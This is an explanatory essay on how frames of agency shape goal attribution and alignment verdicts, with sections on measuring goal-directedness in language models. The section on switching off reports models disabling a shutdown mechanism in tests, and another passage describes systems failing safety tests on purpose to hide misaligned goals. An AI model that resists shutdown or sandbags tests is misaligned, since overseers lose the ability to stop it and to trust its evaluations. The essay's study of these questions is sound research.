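# Frames of agency and what they imply for the goals and alignment of AI systems

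## What a frame of agency is and what it fixes

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. People, animals and companies are the usual examples. Software developers now also use the word for AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Philosophers of mind, decision theorists, economists and biologists each have a procedure for deciding whether something is an agent and what its goal is, and these procedures can give different answers about the same system. A frame of agency is the set of choices behind such a procedure. These choices determine what counts as the system, its actions, its goal and its adaptation, and what the system would have to do to count as aligned.

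In 2025, Jonas Hallgren, a researcher who compares how different sciences model agents, illustrated such disagreement with the example of a fully automated firm made up of many AI systems working together. He suggests that an economist would call the firm aligned because it follows market regulations, responds to prices and raises shareholder value. A decision theorist would agree, because the component systems pursue exactly the objectives their designers gave them. A researcher who studies cooperation would call the same firm misaligned because it intensifies a race among competitors and creates risks that no single company has a reason to prevent. A biologist would also call it misaligned, seeing an organisation so tuned for short-term efficiency that a serious shock could wipe it out, much as one disease can kill a whole field of identical plants.

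Hallgren asserts these verdicts without deriving them. He does not specify the firm's product, its written objective or its competitors' payoffs. To derive the cooperation verdict, for example, he would need to state at least what each competitor gains by racing and what all of them lose by it. The four descriptions do not appear to contradict one another, however, so one firm could fit them all. The question "is the firm aligned?" would then have no single answer until someone made it more precise.

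### Agents, goals and alignment

A household thermostat illustrates the vocabulary. Its policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, is to switch the heating on below 20°C and off above 20°C. Its goal, if it has one, is a room at 20°C. A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each a number, which the system is said to maximise. The thermostat's could be minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20°C, so a room at 15°C scores −5. An engineer can work out the policy from the wiring, but the goal and the utility function are interpretations of that policy. Goal attribution is the step from evidence about a system to the claim that it pursues a particular goal.

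Alignment adds the judgement that a system does what it should. That judgement is incomplete until someone says which system is meant, whom it should be aligned with, and by what standard. Hallgren's economist means the firm as a whole, judges it on behalf of shareholders and regulators, and uses returns and legal compliance as the standard. The decision theorist means the component systems and compares their behaviour with the objectives on file. The student of cooperation includes the firm's competitors in the system and judges it on behalf of everyone who bears the risk. The biologist means the firm over a long stretch of time and uses survival as the standard, but Hallgren does not say whom the firm would be failing if it collapsed.

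Once these questions are answered, most of the conflict disappears, because a firm can both serve its shareholders this year and endanger the public over ten years. An alignment verdict is therefore a judgement, made within a frame, about whether a system does what it should by that frame's standard and for the parties the frame includes. The system being judged is also harder to identify for AI than for a thermostat, because it could be a trained network, the character that network presents in conversation, or the product built around both.

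The word "agent" also has no settled meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. It reports that the standard theory explains action through the agent's mental states, but that some philosophers extend agency to beings incapable of intentional action. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the AI field in *Defining AI Agents* and found that researchers there have no standard definition either. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that refunds a customer by following a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

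### Four conditions, and a choice behind each

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no better definition of agency will remove the disagreement. They are researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, and nearly all of them work at Google DeepMind. They claim that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, and defend this by breaking a standard account of agency into parts and showing that each part requires a decision from outside the system.

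The account goes back to 2009, when Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings; it must be the active source of its interaction with them; and it must regulate that interaction according to a norm. Their cases show what each condition excludes:

- A gas in a container fails the first, because only the container gives it limits.
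- A kitten warming up against its mother fails the second. The warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the mother is the one doing something.
- The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail the third: the movements come from the person and answer to no norm.
- A bacterium that swims toward food under the control of its own metabolism passes all three.

Abel and colleagues divide the third condition into having a goal and adapting behaviour in pursuit of it, which makes four.

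The first thing a frame fixes is the boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick belongs to the person or to the world the person is exploring. The boundary is similarly ambiguous for a learning program that processes its observations through a neural network. It could enclose every layer of the network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice matters because the best available policy can change with the boundary.

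Next, the system must be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings is a good candidate, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. For less clear cases, Abel and colleagues draw on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails this test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues find that in most reinforcement-learning systems the training process is an agent, but the policy frozen after training generally is not. The result depends on which variables the observer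 includes in the causal model.

The goal condition causes the most trouble, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill, and a broken thermostat whose output never changes behaves as if its goal were to set the room to 20°C. Behaviour alone never singles out one goal, so an observer needs a principle for discarding the trivial ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle is to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The broken thermostat probably has no goal by this principle, since "the output never changes" predicts its behaviour just as well. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a stricter principle, that behaviour shows agency only if the objective driving it belongs to the system itself. If a language model deceives because someone gave it an objective,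 the deception would not show agency by this stricter principle, because the supplied objective already explains everything the model did. The same model could still have a goal by Dennett's principle.

The last condition is adaptation. A working thermostat heats at 18°C and stops at 22°C, so it adapts if any change of output with input counts as adaptation. Another observer may call this a fixed rule, because the thermostat always does the same thing at a given temperature. Abel and colleagues see no fact about the thermostat that favours either reading, so one has to say beforehand which changes of behaviour count.

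Abel and colleagues use "reference frame" to mean these four decisions together: a boundary, a reference object such as a set of causal variables, a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and a class of changes that count as adaptation. Agency requires all four conditions, so any judgment about whether a system is an agent depends on all four decisions. Alignment needs a fifth decision, about the parties and the standard, which Abel and colleagues do not discuss. From here on, "frame" refers to all five decisions.

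### What the argument leaves open

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, with no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof of the thesis. They also say it is unclear which rules for choosing among frames are defensible. They mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible rule, following Dennett, and leave the comparison of candidates to later work.

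The missing proof matters for two reasons. First, two of the four supporting claims are only that two plausible choices give opposite answers in some cases, or in many; the other two cover "nearly all" cases. A human being could therefore still count as an agent on every reasonable choice. Second, even if each condition holds under some choices and fails under others, any choice that satisfies one condition might always defeat another. The system would then be a non-agent in every frame, although each condition taken singly is frame-dependent. To rule this out, someone would have to show that an observer can make the choices independently of one another for the system in question. That may well be true of thermostats, but Abel and colleagues do not show it in general.

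A different objection comes from the 2009 account itself. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an observer can draw a line around almost anything, which is why they think such a line is not enough to make something an agent. On their view, an agent must define its own boundary and generate its own norms. A cell does this because it builds its own membrane and breaks down unless its reactions run a certain way. If the boundary came from an observer, that observer would need a boundary too, and another observer to supply it, without end. A robot that owes its unity and purpose to a designer does not meet their standard. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still holds a similar view, describing agents as a distinct form of causation in which norms take the place of laws.

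So Abel and colleagues adopted the conditions but dropped the demand that the system meet them without an observer's help. They do not defend the omission. They could reply that "include every process that depends on the others and helps keep them going" is itself a rule for drawing boundaries, so using it amounts to choosing a frame. The rule also does not always pick out one system. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and they allow several self-maintaining organisations to overlap in the same matter, so someone still has to say which one is under discussion. The objection is a strong one against Abel and colleagues' free use of the word "arbitrary" for the choice of frame, because a boundary that a cell maintains is less arbitrary than one drawn around a desk and a lamp. It is a weaker objection to their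 thesis that a verdict depends on a frame.

### Relative answers can be wrong

A claim that depends on a frame can still be false. Velocity is an example. If a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is her "real" velocity, but it would be false to say that she is moving at 10 metres per second relative to the ground.

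Once an observer has fixed the frame, a verdict on agency can be right or wrong. In a lenient frame, any goal consistent with the output might count as a goal, and any change of output with input as adaptation. A broken thermostat whose output never changes has a goal in this frame but does not adapt, so it would be wrong to call it an agent in this frame.

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then swaps the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten,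 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Choosing left now finds the cheese with probability 0.70. The mouse passes the test only if it switches to the left, adapting its policy to the change in what its actions bring about. The experimenter chose the variables but does not control how the mouse responds.

Frames can also be better or worse than one another. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, made a similar case about agency two decades earlier, somewhat more formally. Their equivalent of a frame is a level of abstraction: a finite set of observables, each with a stated range of values and a stated feature of the system that it represents. A program that learns looks adaptive to a customer who sees only its interactions, but someone reading the code sees it following fixed rules, and at that level it does not meet their definition of an agent.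 They deny that this makes all levels equally good. Levels can differ in how well they cohere with other levels, how fully they use the same data, and how well they provide the explanations and predictions someone wants of the system. The last criterion depends on that person's purpose, so there will not always be a single best level.

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) shows how two frames can lead to different predictions about a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds short routes through mazes to food. A control theorist models each tube of the organism as a feedback loop that pulls its density toward a set point. The model has no memory beyond the present state, so the theorist predicts no learning from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats regions of the organism as competent sub-agents and predicts adaptive responses to new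 disturbances that go beyond simple feedback. An experiment could distinguish between these predictions. Hallgren thinks different predictions hold in different conditions, though his evidence is a review of existing work.

The comparison with velocity fails in one respect. Physics has a rule for converting a velocity in one frame into the velocity in another (here, add 30), but Abel and colleagues give no such rule for agency. Nobody can compute the biologist's verdict on Hallgren's firm from the economist's, so each has to go back to the firm and collect different evidence.

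### Hidden failures

Every frame leaves things out, and some of them can matter. Let D(s) be the description of system s in a given frame. A hidden failure occurs when s₁ fails and s₂ does not, even though their descriptions are identical, so that D(s₁) = D(s₂). This definition is the reference's own. Any verdict on whether a system fails that depends only on D will be the same for both systems, and therefore wrong about one of them.

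Floridi and Sanders describe a similar idea, which they call files-chess. An observer watches a game of chess but sees only which pieces stand on each file, the columns that run from player to player. A rook that moves along its file seems to stay where it was, and captures seem to happen at random. Watching longer doesn't help, because different positions look the same. A second observer who sees only the ranks, the rows that run across the board, has the same difficulty in the other direction. Floridi and Sanders point out that the two views together recover the game. This holds if each piece keeps its own label. If two rooks are interchangeable, placing them on a1 and b2 gives the same files and ranks as placing them on a2 and b1, so adding a second frame is not guaranteed to reveal every hidden failure.

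Hallgren's firm can show the same thing. Suppose two such firms have identical prices, contracts, profits and legal records, but one runs all its component systems on a single AI model and the other uses several. A flaw in that single model halts the first firm and leaves the second running at reduced capacity. An economist who had only the market record could not have told the firms apart beforehand. By contrast, a more careful audit could find fraud in the accounts without any change of frame.

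AI safety researchers worry about a case of the same form. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. If only behaviour under test counts as evidence, the frame can give this system the same description as a system without such goals. The difference might appear later, in a situation the testers did not create, or in evidence about the system's internal workings.

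### Five frames side by side

Hallgren's four specialists correspond to four of the five frames below. The fifth is the intentional stance, Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. "Principal" in the second and third rows means the person or body the agent is meant to act for. Each row simplifies a field that has its own disputes.

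| Frame | Evidence used | What counts as a goal | What counts as alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Behaviour, and how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts it | The desire that, together with plausible beliefs, best predicts what the system does | The desires that best predict the system are ones its users or overseers would endorse |
| Maximiser of expected utility | Choices among options whose outcomes are uncertain | The utility function whose expected value the choices maximise | That utility function ranks outcomes as the principal would |
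| Market actor or party to a contract | Prices, budgets, contract terms, and what the actor chose when it could afford something else | The preference that those choices reveal | Given the incentives and rules in force, the actor's own best choice also serves the principal |
| Member of a group that must cooperate | How each member's conduct changes the results for the others | Each member's own payoff, set against the joint outcome open to the group | Members reach and keep an outcome that leaves the affected parties better off than separate pursuit of self-interest would |
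| Living or evolving system | How the system maintains itself under disturbance, and which variants persist or spread | The conditions the system must keep up in order to continue, or the traits that selection favours | The system withstands shocks, and what keeps it going stays compatible with the people who depend on it |

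## The intentional stance and how it is measured

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something, such as an alarm clock, will do. From the physical stance, an observer finds out what the clock is made of and applies the laws of physics. This works in principle for everything but is usually far too laborious. From the design stance, the observer ignores the springs or chips and assumes that the clock will do what its maker built it to do, which is to ring at the time on the dial. This assumption fails if the clock breaks or someone fills it with liquid helium, and the observer then has to return to the physical stance.

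The intentional stance is for systems whose design is also too complicated to use. Someone playing against a chess computer rarely knows its program. She can still predict that it won't take her knight if taking it would lose a rook, because the computer knows where that line of play leads and does not want to lose the rook. The procedure has four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
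3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

The intentional stance depends mainly on the word "ought", and Dennett gives default rules for applying it. An observer should assume that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available through its experience. A party guest could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but forms no belief about it because they have no use for it. False beliefs need a special history, such as a lie from a friend whom the believer had good reason to trust. For desires, the observer starts with a basic list for people (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds whatever those people believe to be the best means to those ends. The observer also starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward.

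These defaults come from long experience with people and animals, and much of that experience does not apply to a language model, which has no hunger, for example. Its prompt gives it a task, its training gives it other tendencies, and an observer has to guess which will prevail when they conflict. Researchers who disagree about what a model wants mostly disagree at the third step.

### What makes an attribution true

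Dennett holds that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see them, and that the only way to confirm them is to check how well the stance predicts behaviour. He thus rejects the choice between two views of belief. One compares it to a virus, which a person either has or doesn't, and which a good enough examination of the brain would reveal. The other compares it to having style, where the answer depends on what the questioner is interested in. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He grants that if astrology reliably predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems" in the same way, though as far as anyone knows there are no such people.

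The intentional stance seems to work on too many things. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also quotes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. If successful prediction were enough for something to have desires, lightning would have them. The stance must also predict better than a simpler description would, and for a broken thermostat it doesn't.

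Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, clarified the comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. An observer can compute every cell at every step, or say "a glider is heading for the corner" and predict the next hundred steps with almost no computation. The glider is real because that description is so much shorter than the full list of cells, and beliefs and desires are real in the same sense. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage from the earlier essay about a Martian who charts the physical path of everything but lacks the intentional strategy. The Martian's physics is right, but it has missed a pattern, so a human's successful predictions about other humans would look miraculous to it.

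In this frame, a system is aligned if the desires that best predict its behavior are acceptable. Suppose a company runs a customer-service program. The company will probably be content if a desire to resolve complaints best predicts the program's replies. But if a desire for customers to stop writing predicts them better, the program is misaligned, even if most customers never notice a difference. The two desires lead to the same reply whenever a quick answer solves the problem, but to different replies when the problem is tedious and a polite brush-off could make the customer give up. Telling which desire the program has, in this sense, requires measuring how well each one predicts its replies.

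### Agent or device

The first of these measurements comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two kinds of description. A device maps inputs to outputs directly, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent has a goal and takes the actions that serve it, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer who starts out undecided between the two can then apply Bayes' rule to the system's recorded actions:

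P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the actions the system took, and M_device is the same average for the device descriptions. Both averages include every description, not just the one that turned out to fit best. A goal that is compatible with any action assigns a low probability to each, so it scores badly.

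Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The candidate devices react only to the last move and to whatever is in the next cell, which still leaves about 280 trillion possible sets of rules. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

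| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes target midway, if agents must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
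| Changes target midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The odds in favour of an agent are roughly 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon and about 98,000 to 1 for the clumsy route to the blue one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so simple reactions are unlikely to produce even an inefficient path to it.

The two rows on changing target describe the same path. An observer who assumes that agents stick to their goals will call the triangle a device, while one who lets agents change their goals will call it an agent, both by enormous odds. The test has a different weakness on the random path. It gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but only because the device description did slightly less badly than the agent description. A third option, "neither", which gave each of the 100 moves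 a probability of one in four, would have scored 138.6 and beaten both.

The distinction between agents and devices starts to fade when the observer considers enough device descriptions. If the observer allows every possible program as a device and favours short ones, one of those programs will consist of a general planner plus a goal. The agent description's advantage over the devices can then never exceed the length of the planner's code, however long the record grows. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for their computing time as well as their length, which weakens the effect. This is a formal version of the Martian's position. An observer with unlimited computing power has little need of goals, so whether goals are worth attributing depends partly on how much the observer can compute.

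They also point out that it can still make sense to take the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system. For example, the Go program AlphaGo contains a network that proposes moves without any search. Saying "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than giving a full description of the network, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

### Scoring a mouse

A probability of being an agent leaves out how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of that, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system is pursuing a given utility function U with some degree of competence, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a policy π,

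MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

D is each decision the system makes, Pa_D is what it can observe when making that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Each candidate π′ is a prediction of the system's decisions based on U. There is one for each level of success at U, and it is as random as possible while achieving that level, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does at U. The formula uses the candidate that best predicts what the system does.

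Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision like this, the candidates give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to approach the cheese. To predict the real mouse best, the candidate must also approach with probability 0.8, so e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Its average log-probability is

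0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A coin toss would score log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable on the hypothesis that it wants cheese, so its goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, while that of a mouse that picks a side at random is 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula allows β to be negative and a large negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they measure how unlikely a system's performance on U is to be accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They add that anyone who prefers a signed measure can multiply the score by −1 when the system does worse than random. Judging alignment requires the sign, because an assistant that always chooses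 the best investment for its client gets the same unsigned score as one that always chooses the worst.

The size of the score is also easy to misread. Its upper limit grows with the number of decisions and options, so ten choices like the mouse's would allow a maximum of 6.9. The score can also fall while the system's behaviour stays optimal. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where a windblown agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, optimal agents scored lower on that goal. Many other policies would also have reached it, so success was weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the agents' behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents were heading for the nearest goal squares, and a preference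 for those squares explained their paths better than the goal they had been given.

The search over utility functions needs limits. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. The observer has to choose variables in the world beyond the system's actions, and may leave out the one relevant to its goal. A low score therefore shows only that there is little evidence of a goal involving the chosen variables.

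Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They generate some policies by solving for random reward functions and others at random, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The more likely the classifier rates a new policy to be from the first group, the more goal-directed the policy is taken to be. In small artificial worlds, the most informative feature was whether a policy avoided actions that leave it where it already is. Avoiding such actions is reasonable evidence that a policy pursues some goal, but judging its alignment requires knowing which goal.

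### How hard language models try

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be pursuing it, and the measures so far do not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by asking how much of its own ability a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

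A model scores 0 if it did no better than chance and 1 if it did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it still did badly.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings would halve it. To find out how well a model *can* measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which blocks were chosen using estimates with errors of that size. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of about 15 cm. If the simulated towers averaged, say, 18 cm and the model's own towers averaged 17 cm, its score would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67.

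In three more tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random slips and irrelevant text, and do all of this when the blocks' heights were unknown. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involve measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, took none, and built a poor pair of towers.

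The length of the conversation cannot fully explain the gap. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single long conversation, the models mostly did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models also ranked in roughly the same order from task to task. The method is still current, but the ranking is out of date. Developers have since replaced all eight models, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering because they tended to invent the environment's replies.

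A low score can be interpreted in more than one way from the intentional stance. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its output short and finish promptly. A model pursuing both a tall tower and a short conversation will stop measuring early, and would be scored as half-hearted about the tower even though it was pursuing both goals quite efficiently. Deciding between these interpretations would require varying how much work measuring takes while keeping the rest of the task the same.

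### Wrong moves from wrong beliefs

Dennett's procedure assigns beliefs along with desires, and a mistaken belief can make a determined agent look aimless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by looking inside the model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square in grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with the whole grid visible. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in full mazes.

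Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of this behaviour, and adding "and is somewhat drawn to keys" predicts more of it. The researchers suspect that the attraction comes from text about games in the training data.

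They next trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It labelled around 70% of cells correctly, locating the model and the goal approximately but the walls poorly. The researchers treated this imprecise map as what the model believed. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance, so false beliefs explain fewer of the errors than that figure suggests. The result is still reasonable evidence that many of the errors came from misreading the grid rather than from no longer pursuing the goal.

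It is unclear whether the model uses the map, because a probe can extract information that plays no part in the model's decisions. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choice of moves changed only if they intervened at every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link as an open question. For now, the decoded map gives an observer a better-informed guess at step two of Dennett's procedure than assuming that the model believes whatever the prompt showed it.

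### Do models resist being switched off?

Attributions of a desire to survive have caused the most alarm. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models disabled a shutdown mechanism during a test and carried on with their task. The models were working through a few simple maths problems and learned partway through that the machine would switch off before they finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the mechanism in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt did not mention accepting a shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt asked it to allow one.

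Later that year Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model treated the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Resistance fell to zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. o3's rate of resistance was therefore 79% with no instruction to allow shutdown, 7% with a request to allow it, and 0% with a clear order of priority, although the last figure comes from a different team's runs.

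Both sides attribute to the models a desire that predicts their behavior. "It wants to keep running" and "it wants to finish the problems" each predict sabotage in the original test, because shutting down would frustrate either desire. The predictions differ once the prompt ranks the two instructions, since a model that wants to do its assigned job no longer has a reason to interfere, while one that wants to survive still does. If survival mattered enough to cause sabotage in even 5% of the clarified runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The DeepMind team also removed the conflict by simply asking the models to shut themselves down, and the models always complied. The survival hypothesis therefore predicts the behavior of these three models clearly less well.

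It may not do worse for every model. In a later series of more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Palisade found that some interfered with the mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation there, because a model that ignores an order that often has probably understood it.

Even where the ambiguity explanation holds, it does not mean the model is aligned. The desire that best predicts o3's behavior is something like "finish the task, and accept a shutdown if told that shutdown comes first", which few overseers would endorse. Someone who needs to stop a system in a hurry may not have thought to rank the instructions beforehand, and 7 failures in 100 after a plain request is a high rate for an off switch. The re-analysis still attributes an unwelcome goal to the model, but one that is less sinister and probably easier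 to correct.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Nim appeared to be forming sentences in sign language until his trainers studied the videotapes and found that he was largely echoing the signs of the people in front of him. Summerfield and colleagues find the same three faults in both fields: researchers readily see human traits, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a theory that defines in advance what counts as evidence.

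The criticism fits Palisade's first reports better than it fits the field as a whole. The rewritten prompt and the grid without a door are the sort of controls that would have exposed Nim early. The charge that researchers see human traits in models is harder to assess. Everitt and colleagues wonder at one point whether models become "less impatient" near the end of a task, which Summerfield and colleagues might see as an example of the problem. A follower of Dennett would ask only whether calling a model "impatient" predicts anything that saying it "takes fewer readings early in a long task" does not. The word should be dropped if it doesn't, but if it also predicts hasty work on quite different tasks, it has passed the test.

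### Does ChatGPT want anything?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to credit a chatbot with desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In its usual form, interpretationism is the view that to have a belief or desire is just to be a system that can be interpreted well as having it. If they are right to start there, we can work out what ChatGPT wants by asking which set of desires makes the best sense of what it does, without first settling whether it is conscious or finding a desire somewhere in its network.

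An obvious goal to attribute to a chatbot is the one its developers aimed for. Companies commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and assuming that a chatbot wants to be those things lets an observer correctly predict much of its behavior with little effort. The observer can predict that it will answer a question about tax, correct a misquoted poem and refuse to help with a burglary, without knowing anything about its network. A list of the billions of numbers that determine its next word is more accurate in principle, but useless to anyone without a computer. The same is true of AlphaGo's weights compared with the description "wants to win at Go".

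But the fit is uneven. A chatbot also flatters people, makes up references and changes its manner when a user asks it to play a villain. An interpretationist can explain some of this by adding desires (for approval, perhaps) or by assuming less rationality, but each addition makes the description longer and its predictive success less impressive. A separate problem is whether the desires belong to the network or to a character it is playing. And if two sets of desires predicted a chatbot's behavior equally well in every situation, an interpretationist would have no other basis for choosing between them, and would have to say that there is no fact about which set it really has.

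The more serious objection is that even if a desire fits a system's past behaviour, that alone is no reason to expect the system to pursue it in new circumstances. Interpretationists attribute the desires that fit behaviour so far, but more than one goal always fits the same behaviour. This matters because people worry about an AI system's goals in order to know what it will do in situations that have not yet arisen, perhaps with more power than it has now.

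Suppose that the cheese in the mouse's box is always on the side with a lamp, and that the mouse always goes there. It scores 0.69 for cheese and 0.69 for light. If someone moves the lamp to the other side, at least one of these attributions will fail, but the earlier scores cannot be used to predict which. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their measure describes behaviour in the situations where it was taken, and two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores because a different first move leads them into different situations. An observer who had seen chatbots only in polite conversation would have much the same trouble telling whether they want to be helpful or have another goal that produces the same behaviour in that setting.

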